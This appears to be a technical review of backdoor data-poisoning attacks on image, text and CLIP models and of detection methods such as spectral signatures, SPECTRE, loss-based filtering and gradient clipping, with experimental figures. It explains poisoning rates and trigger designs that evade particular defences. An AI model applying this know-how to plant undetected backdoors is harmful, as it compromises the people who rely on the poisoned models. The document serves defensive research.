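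Tran and colleagues counted a backdoor as successful if its success rate was about 90% or more, and 250 poisoned images were sometimes too few to reach that level. Their two illustrated attacks, which used a grey pixel on planes and a brown pixel on cars, needed 500 images. A second type of network also often needed 500. When they repeated the experiments with other random triggers, they reported similar results only for the runs in which the backdoor was successful. Their evidence is therefore strongest for backdoors that the network had learned well, which are also the easiest to detect.

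Tran and colleagues tested the method on a class whose clean images vary a great deal. They merged cats and dogs into a single class called "pets" and added marked images of cars to it. The method removed every poisoned image in all eight runs. When they instead added marked images of pets to the car class, it left at most six. However, cars differ from both cats and dogs, so this was an easier test than adding marked images of one animal to a class of other animals.

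### Small groups and SPECTRE

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) studies attacks with fewer poisoned images. The researchers marked images of trucks with a single pixel, labeled them "deer" and added them to CIFAR-10's 5,000 deer images. The table compares Tran and colleagues' test, which uses only the top direction, with the paper's new method, also called SPECTRE. Each success rate comes from a single training run.

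| Poisoned images added | Attack success, no defence | Removed by top-direction test | Attack success after retraining | Removed by SPECTRE | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 471 | 0.4% | 500 | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 103 | 88.0% | 249 | 0.1% |
| 125 | 62.7% | 0 | 83.4% | 122 | 0.0% |
| 62 | 33.1% | 0 | 51.9% | 59 | 0.0% |
| 31 | 7.5% | 0 | 2.3% | 30 | 0.0% |
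| 15 | 0.1% | 0 | 0.1% | 0 | 0.0% |

The attack starts to work at roughly 64 poisoned images, but the top-direction test starts to detect it only at roughly 256. An attacker who uses a number in between can plant a backdoor that the test will miss. With 125 poisoned images, the test removed about 187 clean deer images and none of the poisoned truck images, which made the poisoned images a larger share of the class. Hayase and colleagues think this is why attack success rose from 62.7% to 83.4%, although differences between training runs may also have contributed.

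The top-direction test fails when clean images vary more in some other direction than the class varies in the trigger's direction. Suppose clean representations have a variance of 100 in direction A and 1 in direction B, and the poisoned images add 5.7 in direction B. The total variance is then about 100 in A and 6.7 in B, so the test uses A and misses the poisoned images. If the defender first divides each coordinate by the standard deviation of the clean data, which is called whitening, the variances become about 1 and 6.7, and B becomes the top direction.

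However, the defender doesn't know which images are clean. Whitening with the standard deviations of the whole class would divide B by the inflated value of √6.7, leaving a variance of 1 in both directions, so neither would stand out. SPECTRE therefore uses robust statistics to estimate the covariance of the clean images despite the poisoned ones. Hayase and colleagues tested the method on 125 trucks with one pixel. It found none of them without whitening, 51 when whitening with the ordinary covariance, and 124 with the robust estimate.

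The covariance is hard to estimate because the representations have 4,096 dimensions. The covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and the class has only about 5,000 images. SPECTRE therefore first reduces the representations to fewer dimensions, at most about 100 in the experiments. Keeping too few may discard the dimension that contains the trigger, while keeping too many makes the robust estimate unreliable. The method tries different numbers of dimensions and picks the one that gives the highest average outlier score. It identifies the target class the same way, and in the experiments it chose correctly for every attack with a success rate above 33%.

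After whitening, SPECTRE scores each image by combining its distance from the mean with its position along the top directions. Neither measure is reliable alone. When 500 poisoned truck images had the same trigger pixel, the top direction alone missed 118, distance alone missed three, and the combined score missed none. When 62 poisoned truck images each had one of three trigger pixels, distance alone missed 22, while the top direction alone and the combined score each missed five.

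Using several triggers makes the poisoned images less coherent. Suppose the 5% of outliers in the earlier example split into three equal groups that each move 11 units, in directions at right angles to one another. Each group adds only about 2 to the variance in its direction, compared with 5.7 when all the outliers move in the same direction. Hayase and colleagues marked each poisoned training image with one of three pixels, then put all three on the test images. With 500 poisoned images, the top-direction test removed only 147, and the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. SPECTRE removed 486 and eliminated the backdoor.

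SPECTRE also worked against Turner and colleagues' correct-label attack. In one version, 62 altered deer images with a mark in every corner were enough to make the attack succeed 85.6% of the time. SPECTRE removed all 62, while the top-direction test removed none. These images were correctly labeled and came from the target class, so the difference between trucks and deer can't explain why they stood out.

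Hayase and colleagues repeated some of the pixel attacks with nine other pairs of classes, and the results were less consistent. With 500 poisoned images and one pixel, the top-direction test removed between 195 and 491 of the poisoned images, and it brought attack success below 5% for only three of the nine pairs. Tran and colleagues reported much better results, which suggests that the test's performance depends on the choice of attack or on details of the training. SPECTRE removed at least 493 poisoned images in every case.

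SPECTRE also failed in a test with a three-pixel trigger and only 125 poisoned images. It removed just one of the 125 marked dogs from the cat class, and the attack succeeded 67% of the time after retraining. Hayase and colleagues suspect that the network had already merged the representations of clean and poisoned images before the layer they examined. The proof behind the robust estimate can't rule this out, because it only concerns how accurately one can estimate the covariance, not whether poisoned images differ from clean ones. It also assumes that clean data are normally distributed and requires far more samples than a CIFAR-10 class contains.

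### When the groups are not separate

These methods all assume latent separability, meaning that clean and poisoned samples with the same label have clearly different representations. Khaddaj and colleagues list it among the assumptions behind existing defences. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) confirmed in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* that it holds for many known attacks, then designed new attacks that reduced the separation and evaded such defences.

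Researchers have also tested the idea outside image classification. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the top-direction test to models of program code. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025) applies activation clustering to speech models that perform several tasks. For one attack, the poisoned samples formed no visible cluster on the task of recognizing a speaker's age.

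A particular test can also fail to separate two groups that are separable. Hayase and colleagues found directions that clearly separated the trucks from the deer even when the top direction did not. A failed test may therefore mean that the defender looked in the wrong direction, or that the two groups aren't separable in that layer.

### Local density in image-caption models

Many newer image models learn from captions instead of a fixed list of labels. CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining) trains one network on images and another on text, so that an image's representation is close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. To classify a photograph, a user compares its representation with those of phrases such as "a photo of a banana". The training data have no classes, so a defender can't examine the images one class at a time, the way Tran and colleagues did.

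Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, studied attacks on CLIP models trained on 2.3 million image-caption pairs from the web. In their main attack, the poisoned images had a small checkered patch and captions about bananas. Poisoning 0.01% of the pairs, about 230, was enough for the attack to reach a 100% success rate.

They found that the poisoned images lay in sparse regions of the representation space, far from clean images. To measure this, they compared each image with a random batch of 2,048 pairs and found the distance to its 16th nearest neighbor, d₁₆. One of their scores compares this distance with the same distance for each of the neighbors:

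score(q) = average of d₁₆(q)/d₁₆(o) over the 16 nearest neighbors o of q

An image with a d₁₆ of 0.8 whose neighbors have a d₁₆ of 0.4 gets a score of 2. An image in a region of even density gets a score of about 1.

The poisoned images lie close to one another, like the samples Koh and colleagues used to evade a nearest-neighbor detector. The random batches matter because they usually separate these images. If 0.01% of the data is poisoned, a batch of 2,048 contains only 0.2 poisoned pairs on average, so a poisoned image usually has only clean neighbors in its batch, and these are far away.

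This can't be the whole explanation, because when 5% of the data is poisoned, a batch contains about 100 poisoned pairs, more than enough to supply 16 near neighbors, yet d₁₆ still ranked almost every poisoned image above every clean one. The poisoned images must also have been further from one another than clean images usually are from their neighbors. At 10%, the score based on neighbors fell to 63%, where 50% is guessing. Using 256 neighbors instead of 16 brought it back to almost 100%, presumably because a batch contained only about 205 poisoned pairs, too few to supply 256 neighbors.

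These percentages are the probability that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one. For the patch attack on 0.01% of the pairs, the score based on neighbors reached 99.86%. But most of the images it flags will be clean, because poisoned ones are so rare. Catching 95% of the poisoned images requires flagging 0.25% of the clean ones, or about 5,750 clean images along with 218 poisoned ones.

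Correct-label attacks were harder to detect. When Huang and colleagues put the patch only on images whose captions already mentioned the target, the score fell to 97.1%, and catching 95% of these images meant flagging 11% of the clean data. With a different type of image network, the score was 71.5%, but the attack also succeeded much less often, at a rate of 19%. Huang and colleagues suggest that an owner can use the first type of network to clean the data, then train any other type on what remains.

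An owner of web data can often discard many clean pairs without much harm. Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs with the highest scores on a closely related measure and trained new models on the rest. The success rate of the patch attack fell from 100% to 0%, and that of the correct-label attack from 95% to 0%. Removal was less effective when the trigger was a color filter, where the attack still succeeded 9.6% of the time, and when three triggers with different targets were combined, where it succeeded 15% of the time. Accuracy on clean images fell by about one percentage point at most, perhaps because many of the removed pairs were useless. Some of the images, for instance, were notices that the original photograph was no longer available.

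In a later comparison in *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), the same measure reduced the average success rate of nine attacks from 80.4% to 3.7% when 0.5% of the pairs were poisoned. The highest remaining success rate was 11.6%, for an attack designed specifically for CLIP.

When Huang and colleagues examined the unpoisoned web data, they found 798 similar pictures of birthday cakes with identical captions among the high-scoring images. They reconstructed a trigger from their own CLIP model that made the model match 92.4% of test images to the cake caption. A trigger reconstructed from a public model worked on 98.9%. For an ordinary class, great white sharks, the same procedure produced much weaker triggers, with success rates of 45% and 13%. The cake pictures, which are outliers in the network's representation, had apparently created a backdoor even though,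 as far as anyone knows, no attacker planted them.

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *TraceGuard* that an attacker can make each poisoned image-caption pair look normal, but the pairs must still influence training together for the attack to succeed. Their filter looks for traces of this shared influence, such as repeated phrases and images whose neighbors have unrelated captions. It removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned pairs across 19 attacks. But clean data contain shared patterns too, and the filter removed 20% of an unpoisoned dataset drawn from several sources.

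Removing most of a coherent group of poisoned samples may not be enough to remove the backdoor. In one of the 19 attacks, Li and colleagues' filter removed 91% of the poisoned pairs, but the success rate after training was 94%, slightly higher than before. In a separate test of the same attack, removing only the poisoned pairs that the filter had found left a success rate of 79%, while removing every poisoned pair reduced it to 1.6%. In its worst run, Tran and colleagues' method left a much larger share of the poisoned images, 57 out of 250, but the backdoor still almost disappeared.

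## Poisoned digits as samples with unusual loss

Training already computes the loss of every sample, so using loss to find outliers takes little extra computation. In *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection via Differential Privacy*, Du, Jia and Song (2019) treat poisoned samples as outliers that an attacker adds on purpose, and look for them among the samples with the highest loss. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) look among the samples with the lowest loss. Both approaches worked in experiments because a poisoned sample's loss falls as the network learns the backdoor.

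### Loss under an ideal model

Let D be the distribution of clean data, and let l(h, z) be the loss of model h on the labeled sample z. Du and colleagues start from an ideal model h*, the one with the lowest average loss on D. A sample z̃ is an outlier if

l(h*, z̃) − average of l(h*, z) over D ≥ T

where T is a constant that depends only on D.

Suppose an attacker adds a mark to a handwritten 3 and labels it "4". The ideal model recognizes the 3 and gives "4" a probability p of perhaps 0.02. If loss is 1 − p, the marked digit has a loss of 0.98, while clean digits might average 0.02. Digits mislabeled by accident also meet a definition based on unusual loss, while poisoned samples with correct labels may not.

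The marked digit is an outlier under the ideal model h*, but no defender has h*. As with the spam filter, a network that has learned the backdoor can assign poisoned samples a low loss, so the marked digit may not stand out.

The definition is also ambiguous, because several models can tie for the lowest average loss on D. In the two-input example, the scores x₁ and x₁ + 2x₂ both classify every clean point correctly, but only the first misclassifies the poisoned points, so whether those points are outliers depends on which score is treated as ideal. In practice, a network trained only on clean data can stand in for h*, because nothing in that data would teach it to link a mark to a label.

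### Differentially private training

A defender could get closer to the ideal model by limiting how much any one sample can affect training. Du and colleagues do this with differential privacy, which researchers developed to stop published results from revealing whether a particular person's record was in the data. A randomized training method A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets d and d′ that differ in one sample and any set O of possible models,

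Pr[A(d) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(d′) ∈ O] + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, adding one sample can raise the probability of an outcome from 10% to at most 11.1%.

For k samples, the factor e^ε becomes e^(kε). Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) point out in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* that this gives a guarantee against poisoning. Suppose clean training has a 1% chance of producing a network that gives a certain marked digit the attacker's label. With ε = 0.01, 300 poisoned samples can raise this chance to at most e³ × 1%, or about 20%. With ε = 2, which Jagielski and colleagues describe as not uncommon, the limit for just three poisoned samples is e⁶ × 1%, or about 403%, which is meaningless because a probability can't exceed 100%.

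The standard method for neural networks repeats these steps:

1. Pick a random batch of training samples and compute each one's gradient.
2. Shorten every gradient longer than a limit C to length C. This is clipping.
3. Add the gradients together, then add random noise to the sum. In each direction, the noise has a standard deviation of σ × C, where σ is the noise scale.
4. Use the result to adjust the network's parameters.

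Clipping alone gives no privacy guarantee. Without noise, someone who knows the starting weights, the order of the batches and every training sample except one can repeat the training with and without the remaining sample and check which version matches the published network. Clipping brings the two versions closer together, but they still differ, so ε is infinite. A backdoor attacker, however, needs a large change in the network's behavior, so clipping can defeat the attack even though the poisoned samples still leave a faint trace in the weights.

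### A theorem that needs very strong privacy

Du and colleagues prove that private training keeps the loss of outliers above that of clean data. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, and the training set contains n clean samples and c outliers. With probability at least 1 − γ,

loss on z̃ − average clean loss ≥ T − 2·[ξ + (e^ε − 1 + δ)·√(n·ln(2/γ)/2) + e^(cε) − 1 + c·e^(cε)·δ]

Both losses are averages over the randomness in training. The gap would be at least T under the ideal model. The bracket adds up the ways the trained model can differ from the ideal one. The first term, ξ, bounds how far the method's loss on any sample can be from the ideal model's after training on clean data alone. The square root allows for an unlucky draw of clean samples. Each clean sample can change the expected loss by at most e^ε − 1 + δ, and the combined effect of n independent samples grows with √n. The remaining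 terms cover the c outliers. The factor of two appears because these errors can both lower the outlier's loss and raise the clean loss.

The experiments on handwritten digits used 60,000 training images. With γ = 0.05, the square root is about 333. T can't exceed 1, so the bracket has to be below 0.5 for the bound to be positive. Even if ξ and δ are zero and the training set contains no outliers at all, this requires

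333 · (e^ε − 1) < 0.5

and so an ε below about 0.0015. At that value, 300 outliers would add e^0.45 − 1 ≈ 0.57, which is already too much. Covering 300 outliers takes an ε below about 0.00075, and covering 3,000 takes one below about 0.000125.

Training with ε = 0.00075 would add too much noise to be useful. A standard approximation gives a noise scale of roughly 1,000 for the batch size and number of training steps in the experiments, and Du and colleagues found that a scale of 50 already prevented one of their networks from converging well. At a scale of 1,000, ξ would also be large, so the bound would again be negative. The theorem therefore can't cover the 300 or more poisoned samples in their experiments, which used noise scales of at most 0.5. It does describe a real tradeoff, since too little noise lets the network learn the outliers and too much stops it from learning anything.

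### The experiment on handwritten digits

Du and colleagues reused an attack from *BadNets*. They changed four pixels in the corner of randomly chosen MNIST digits and labeled each one as the next digit up. They poisoned 0.5%, 1% or 5% of the training set (300, 600 or 3,000 images). After training a small network, they ranked all the training images from highest to lowest loss.

Their main measure of detection is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). If the first 400 images in the ranking include 270 of the 300 poisoned ones, recall is 90% (270 of 300) and precision is 67.5% (270 of 400). AUPR averages the precision over all levels of recall. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random one scores about the same as the poisoning rate.

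| Poisoning rate (whole set) | Training | AUPR | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Ordinary | 73.0% | 47.9% | 98.9% |
| 0.5% | Clipping only | 91.2% | 0.2% | 97.7% |
| 0.5% | Clipping, noise scale 0.1 | 92.2% | 0.3% | 97.6% |
| 1% | Ordinary | 27.0% | 97.1% | 99.0% |
| 1% | Clipping only | 92.1% | 0.4% | 97.8% |
| 1% | Clipping, noise scale 0.1 | 94.9% | 0.3% | 97.7% |
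| 5% | Ordinary | 14.9% | 98.1% | 99.1% |
| 5% | Clipping only | 95.3% | 0.3% | 97.5% |
| 5% | Clipping, noise scale 0.1 | 95.3% | 0.4% | 97.3% |

With ordinary training, detection gets worse as the number of poisoned images grows, even though the score of a random ranking would rise. At 0.5% poisoning, the network has only half learned the backdoor, so the loss is still high on many poisoned digits. At 1%, it has learned the backdoor almost completely, and the poisoned digits rank lower.

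Even when 5% of the digits are poisoned, a random poisoned digit has a higher loss than a random clean one 79% of the time. But there are 57,000 clean digits, so on average about 12,000 of them have a higher loss than a poisoned one. A defender removing digits from the highest loss down would have to throw away thousands of clean images to get rid of the poisoned ones.

Clipping prevents the network from learning the backdoor, so the loss of the poisoned digits stays high. The attack's remaining success rate is about what ordinary mistakes would produce. The clipped networks misclassify about 2.3% of clean digits, and if these errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, each label would get about 0.26% of the digits.

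Noise contributed very little. At a poisoning rate of 1%, clipping raised AUPR by 65 points, and the best noise level added another three. The defence also roughly doubled the error on clean digits, from about 1% to a little over 2%. Du and colleagues report that private training could take up to 80 times as long per epoch (one pass through the training set).

Noise helped much more with ordinary outliers. In a separate experiment, Du and colleagues mixed pictures of letters into the digits and trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and tries to reconstruct it. Its loss is the reconstruction error, which tends to be higher for unusual images. When letters made up 5% of the training set, AUPR was 84% with ordinary training, 84% with clipping alone and 97% with a noise scale of 5. Even with ordinary training, loss was far better at finding letters than at finding the same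 share of poisoned digits. The comparison is loose because the networks and tasks differ, but the difference is what one would expect if the autoencoder has to learn many letter shapes while the classifier can use the same mark in every poisoned digit.

### Why clipping helps, and how poisoned samples can overcome it

*On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, by Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), shows how the gradients of poisoned samples change during training. The researchers took a network that could already classify small pictures of clothing, added images with a white square in the corner and the label "coat", and continued training. At first, the poisoned images had much larger gradients than the clean ones, but the difference shrank as the network learned to associate the square with the label. Clipping gradients therefore affects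 poisoned samples most strongly before the network has learned the backdoor.

Suppose a batch has 198 clean digits, each with a gradient of length 0.2, and two poisoned ones, each with a gradient of length 10. If the poisoned gradients point the same way, they add up to 20. Clipping with C = 1 reduces this total to 2 and leaves the clean gradients unchanged. Noise with a scale of 0.1 typically changes the sum by about 0.1 in that direction, a twentieth of the poisoned samples' remaining total. This is probably why such small amounts of noise made so little difference.

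Clipping limits each sample's influence separately, so an attacker can compensate by adding more samples that pull in the same direction. Hong and colleagues found this with a targeted attack on a model of customers' purchases, in which the attacker tried to get particular test records misclassified without using a trigger. When the attacker used a single poisoned sample, a clipping limit of 0.1 reduced the success rate from 47% to 9%. When the attacker could use several, the success rate stayed above 94% at every limit, although stricter limits raised the average number of samples needed from 1.1 to 5.4. Adding enough noise reduced the success rate to 7%, but the model lost about three quarters of its accuracy.

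Clipping worked equally well on MNIST at poisoning rates of 0.5% and 5%, although by this reasoning the attack should have become more effective with more poisoned digits. Each batch of 200 images had about one poisoned digit at the lower rate and about ten at the higher. Du and colleagues don't explain why clipping worked equally well. Their attack requires a different wrong answer for each digit, which may be harder to learn in small steps than a single target label. They tested no other backdoor.

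Jagielski and colleagues also found that clipping weakens ordinary backdoor attacks. They used poisoned samples to test how much a trained network reveals about its data. On pictures of clothing, with clipping and no noise, they could use an ordinary backdoor attack to establish only that the privacy loss ε was at least 0.11, although its true value was infinite. Poisoned samples designed with clipping in mind had a more detectable effect on the network. These results measure privacy, not attack success, but they suggest that an attacker who expects clipping can do better than one who doesn't.

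Clipping also lowers accuracy more on harder tasks, so the small loss on MNIST is a poor guide to other datasets. On CIFAR-10 photographs, Hong and colleagues needed a clipping limit of 0.1 to cut the success rate of a single-sample attack from 50% to 21%, and the network lost almost half of its accuracy.

### Samples that the network learns too fast

Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10's training set with nine attacks and tracked the loss during ordinary training. For every attack, the average loss of the poisoned images fell much faster than that of the clean images in the first few epochs. For six of the attacks, the poisoned images' loss was almost zero after two epochs. A network can fit thousands of poisoned images by learning a single link between the trigger and the target label, while clean photographs require it to learn many features. The poisoned images' loss fell faster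 for attacks with higher success rates and for higher poisoning rates.

On MNIST, poisoned digits had a higher loss than clean ones even when the backdoor worked. This is partly because Du and colleagues measured the loss after training had finished. The relative difficulty of clean and poisoned samples probably matters too. Clean MNIST digits are very easy to classify, while the attack required the network to recognize both the digit and the mark. CIFAR-10 photographs are much harder to classify, and in most of the nine attacks a simple trigger was enough to predict the label.

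Removing the samples with the lowest loss doesn't work well by itself, because many clean images have a low loss too after a few more epochs. When Li and colleagues took the 1% of images with the lowest loss after 20 epochs of ordinary training, only 26% of them were poisoned, compared with the 10% they would have got by picking at random. They therefore changed the training loss to

sign(l − γ) · l

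where l is the usual loss of a sample and γ is a threshold, here 0.5. Training lowers the loss of a sample while it is above 0.5 and raises it once it is below. Clean images end up hovering around 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 61% for the correct label. The loss of poisoned images falls so fast that they escape. A likely reason they don't come back is that the push on a sample is proportional to 1 − p, which is 0.39 at the threshold but only 0.01 for an image whose label already has a probability of 99%. With this change, all of the selected images were poisoned.

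This still leaves nine tenths of the poisoned images in the training set. Deleting the selected 1% and training a new network on the rest left the attack's success rate at 100%. Li and colleagues instead used the selected images to remove the backdoor. They trained the network further on the whole set, then finished with 20 epochs that raised the loss on the selected images while keeping it low on the others. This reduced the attack's success rate to 3%. A small sample of the poisoned images is enough because they all share the same trigger and target label, so making the network unlearn 500 of them also makes it unlearn the other 4,500. This wouldn't work with unrelated outliers, which have no such shared pattern.

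Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the method reduced the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 7.7%, and clean accuracy was slightly higher than without a defence. Attacks succeeded more often when the trigger was a faint pattern blended into the whole image (16%) or varied from image to image (18% and 30%). Li and colleagues suspect that blended patterns are hard to isolate because clean photographs can contain similar ones.

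### When fast learning fails as a signal

Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, repeated the test with six attacks on each of three combinations of network and dataset, mostly with 10% of the whole set poisoned. Li and colleagues' method reduced attack success to about 10% or less in 16 of the 18 cases. In one of the other two, attack success fell only to 56%. In the last, a blended trigger on a dataset with 200 classes, the attack still succeeded 99.99% of the time.

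Their own method trains a network to learn little except the backdoor, the reverse of an ideal model that has learned only the clean data. Such a network is easier to get from a poisoned training set because the backdoor is easier to learn. They begin with the half of the training set that has the lowest loss, which contains a disproportionate number of poisoned samples. They train a new network to learn these samples and unlearn the rest, then use it to divide the data again. After several rounds, the network assigns a probability above one half to the labels of most poisoned samples and below one half to those of most clean samples. An early version of the network helps to recover clean images of the target class, which the final version tends to group with poisoned images. Training on the remaining data kept attack success below 2% in all 18 cases, with little loss of accuracy.

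Those tests used high poisoning rates. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Guo, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) tested much lower rates on CIFAR-10. It used a version of Li and colleagues' method that selects the 5% of images with the lowest loss after ten epochs. The trigger was a patch in the corner.

| Attack | Poisoning rate (whole set) | Attack success rate without defence | Poisoned images found |
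|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 5% | 100% | 95% |
| Patch | 0.3% | 99% | 2% |
| Blended trigger, with some triggered images labeled correctly | 5% | 82% | 0% |
| Blended trigger, with some triggered images labeled correctly | 0.3% | 51% | 0% |

At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, the patch attack was almost as effective as before, but the method found only about three of the 150 poisoned images. Picking 5% of the training set at random would have found seven or eight. The poisoned images therefore no longer had an unusually low loss after ten epochs, and may even have had a high one. Li and colleagues succeeded against a similar attack at 1%, but with a different network and different settings, so the two studies don't establish exactly at what poisoning rate the low loss disappears.

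The correctly labeled images with a trigger have a similar effect for a different reason. From them, the network learns that the trigger doesn't always go with the target label, so it can no longer fit the poisoned images quickly by learning a simple link between the two. This also weakens the attack, as the lower success rates show. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) likewise attributes some of its weaker results to attacks that are hard to distinguish from easily learned clean features.

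The signal can also depend on how much of the network the owner trains. People often take a pretrained network and train only its last few layers on their own data. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) tested a detection method that makes a network forget clean data so that poisoned samples stand out with low loss. Poisoned and clean samples separated clearly when the whole network was trained, but many clean samples also had low loss when only the last three layers were trained.

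Guo and colleagues therefore look for both kinds of poisoned sample, using ten trusted images per class. The first check finds the class whose trusted images are most similar to a given image in the network's representation, and compares that class with the image's label. On CIFAR-10, this check found at least 95% of the poisoned images in the attack that includes correctly labeled triggered images, where the network learns the clean data first and the poisoned images still resemble a class other than their label. It found at most 5% of the images with a patch. The second check looks for images far from the trusted ones with the same label, and found at least 98% of the images with a patch, even at a poisoning rate of 0.3%. Together, the checks found between 86% and 100% of the poisoned images in every CIFAR-10 attack in the main comparison.

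## When the trigger is an ordinary feature of the data

Guo and colleagues combined two checks because each missed some attacks. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no check can work without assuming something about the data or the attack, because a trigger may be just another feature of the data.

They give two examples from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labeled photographs. In one, they generated pictures of hats, pasted them onto photographs of cats, and kept the label "cat". After training on these images, a network was more likely to answer "cat" when they pasted a hat onto a picture of something else. Someone inspecting the training set would find cats wearing hats, all correctly labeled. People put hats on cats and photograph them, so such images could easily appear in an unpoisoned dataset.

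In the other example, Khaddaj and colleagues didn't change the training data. ImageNet has a class called "tennis ball", and adding a small picture of a tennis ball to another photograph can make a network trained on the unmodified data classify the photograph as "tennis ball". They also cite earlier work in which adding antlers to CIFAR-10 images made a network more likely to classify them as "deer".

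The hats are a better example of a backdoor trigger than the tennis ball or the antlers, because a hat has nothing to do with being a cat. A photograph with a tennis ball added does contain a tennis ball, so the network's answer isn't clearly wrong, and antlers are good evidence of a deer.

### What a detector can't know

Suppose two identical datasets each contain 100 images of cats in hats. Cat owners took the photographs in one dataset, while an attacker pasted the hats on in the other. The poisoned samples are outliers because of their origin, which can't be determined from the data. A detector that uses only the images and labels must give the same result for both datasets, so it will be wrong about one of them.

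Detectors can still work against real attacks. Unpoisoned photographs almost never have the same black square in the same corner, so a defender who finds 100 that do has good reason to be suspicious. This relies on an assumption about unpoisoned photographs that is usually safe. The hat example shows that such an assumption can be false for some attack, but not that any single attack gets past every detector.

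Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove a formal version of the argument. A detector receives N training samples and has to decide whether an attacker has poisoned them. Clean samples come from a distribution P₀. In a poisoned set, some or all of the samples come from another distribution, P_b. The two distributions must differ substantially: for some set of possible samples, the probabilities they assign must be at least 1 − β apart. The detector's error rate must be at most α for every such pair of distributions. If there are |X| possible samples, this requires

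N ≥ ½·ln(2α) + √( ¼·(ln 2α)² + (β|X| − 1)·ln(1/(2α)) )

If the number of possible samples is infinite, every detector has a worst case in which it does no better than guessing. This holds even for a detector given the exact clean distribution P₀, so collecting more clean data doesn't help.

Suppose an application form has a million possible combinations of answers, all equally common among honest applicants. An attacker secretly picks 10,000 combinations and submits only those, so β is 0.01. If the detector sees 50 forms from this attacker, there is about a 12% chance that any two are the same. Without a repeat, they look like 50 honest forms. By the formula, a detector needs at least 151 forms to reduce its error to 5%. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 color values with 256 levels each, which allows about 10^7,398 different images. For images of this size, the required N has more than 3,600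 digits.

A detector that knew the attacker's 10,000 combinations would do well with a single form, because an honest form matches one of them only 1% of the time. The theorem therefore means that for each detector, some combination of clean data and attack defeats it, not that one attack defeats all detectors. It also allows the clean data to follow any distribution, whereas real photographs have much in common. Pichler and colleagues note that detection can work in specific settings. They also criticize the testing of nearly all published defences, which covered only backdoored models and left out how often a detector raises a false alarm on a clean one.

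### Backdoors that nobody planted

False alarms could be common, because normally trained models often behave as if they had backdoors. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) examined 56 image and text classifiers from the internet. They looked for natural backdoors, which are fixed changes to inputs that make a normally trained model misclassify most of them, although a person would still classify them correctly. They found 315, with at least one in every model.

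In one ImageNet network, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture made the network give the target label to 93.8% of 50,000 test photographs. By comparison, the trigger for one backdoor planted by poisoning covers 4.6% of the picture. In a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, the word "tomatoes" alone changed the result for 90% of test reviews.

Tao and colleagues attribute natural backdoors mainly to the composition of the training data, as with the birthday cakes that Huang and colleagues found in their web data. But Tao's team found the patches by searching for any pixels that would work on the trained model, so the patches needn't resemble anything in the training images. The study therefore shows that a backdoor isn't proof of poisoning, but gives weaker evidence that poisoned samples look like ordinary ones. Scanners designed for planted backdoors found at most 65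 of the natural ones, so many natural backdoors probably differ from the kinds the scanners were designed to find.

An attacker who relies on a natural backdoor is also limited to triggers the model already responds to, whereas poisoning lets the attacker choose the trigger and target label in advance.

*A Novel Latent-Class Attack and Its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2026) describes an attack in which ordinary image content serves as the trigger. The attacker adds training images from a category that the classifier has no label for, and labels them as one of the known classes. An access-control system might learn to treat a certain kind of intruder as authorized. The attacker doesn't alter any image, during training or later, so this isn't a backdoor in the usual sense. The poisoned images have as much in common with one another as the images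 in any correctly labeled class.

To detect the attack, Yang and colleagues search for an input that the trained model classifies confidently even though the input's representation is unlike those of any known class. They need 30 clean images of each known class to learn what those representations look like. The test might wrongly flag a legitimate but unusual kind of car as an attack if it doesn't appear among the 30 car images.

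### What existing detectors assume

Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by their assumptions. Some, such as Tran and colleagues' method and SPECTRE, rely on latent separability. Others assume the trigger is small or has a certain shape, which isn't true of the hats. Levine and Feizi's voting method gives useful guarantees only if every feature needed for good accuracy appears in more samples than the attacker can poison. Khaddaj and colleagues doubt that real datasets meet this condition, because many useful features are rare.

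*Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (Jin, Sun and Rinard, 2021) assumes that training on poisoned samples doesn't improve a model's performance on clean ones, and vice versa. In the spam example, training on 100 advertisements with the heron sentence and the label "legitimate" doesn't help a filter recognize spam, and training on thousands of ordinary emails doesn't teach it that the heron sentence means "legitimate".

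To make this precise, let ε(S | T) be the average error on the samples in S after training on a random part of S and T together, and let ε(S) be the error when T is empty. T is incompatible with S if

ε(S) ≤ ε(S | T)

Jin and colleagues prove that if a dataset consists of two groups that are incompatible in this way, down to their smallest subsets, then the samples that best predict one another all come from one group. More exactly, the smallest subset with the lowest possible ε(S) never mixes the two. Checking every subset would take far too long, so they approximate the search:

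1. Train a model on a random part of the current subset, which at first is the whole dataset.
2. Compute the loss of every sample in the dataset.
3. Keep the samples with the lowest loss as the new subset, and repeat with a smaller share each time.
4. Set the final subset aside and start again with the remaining samples.

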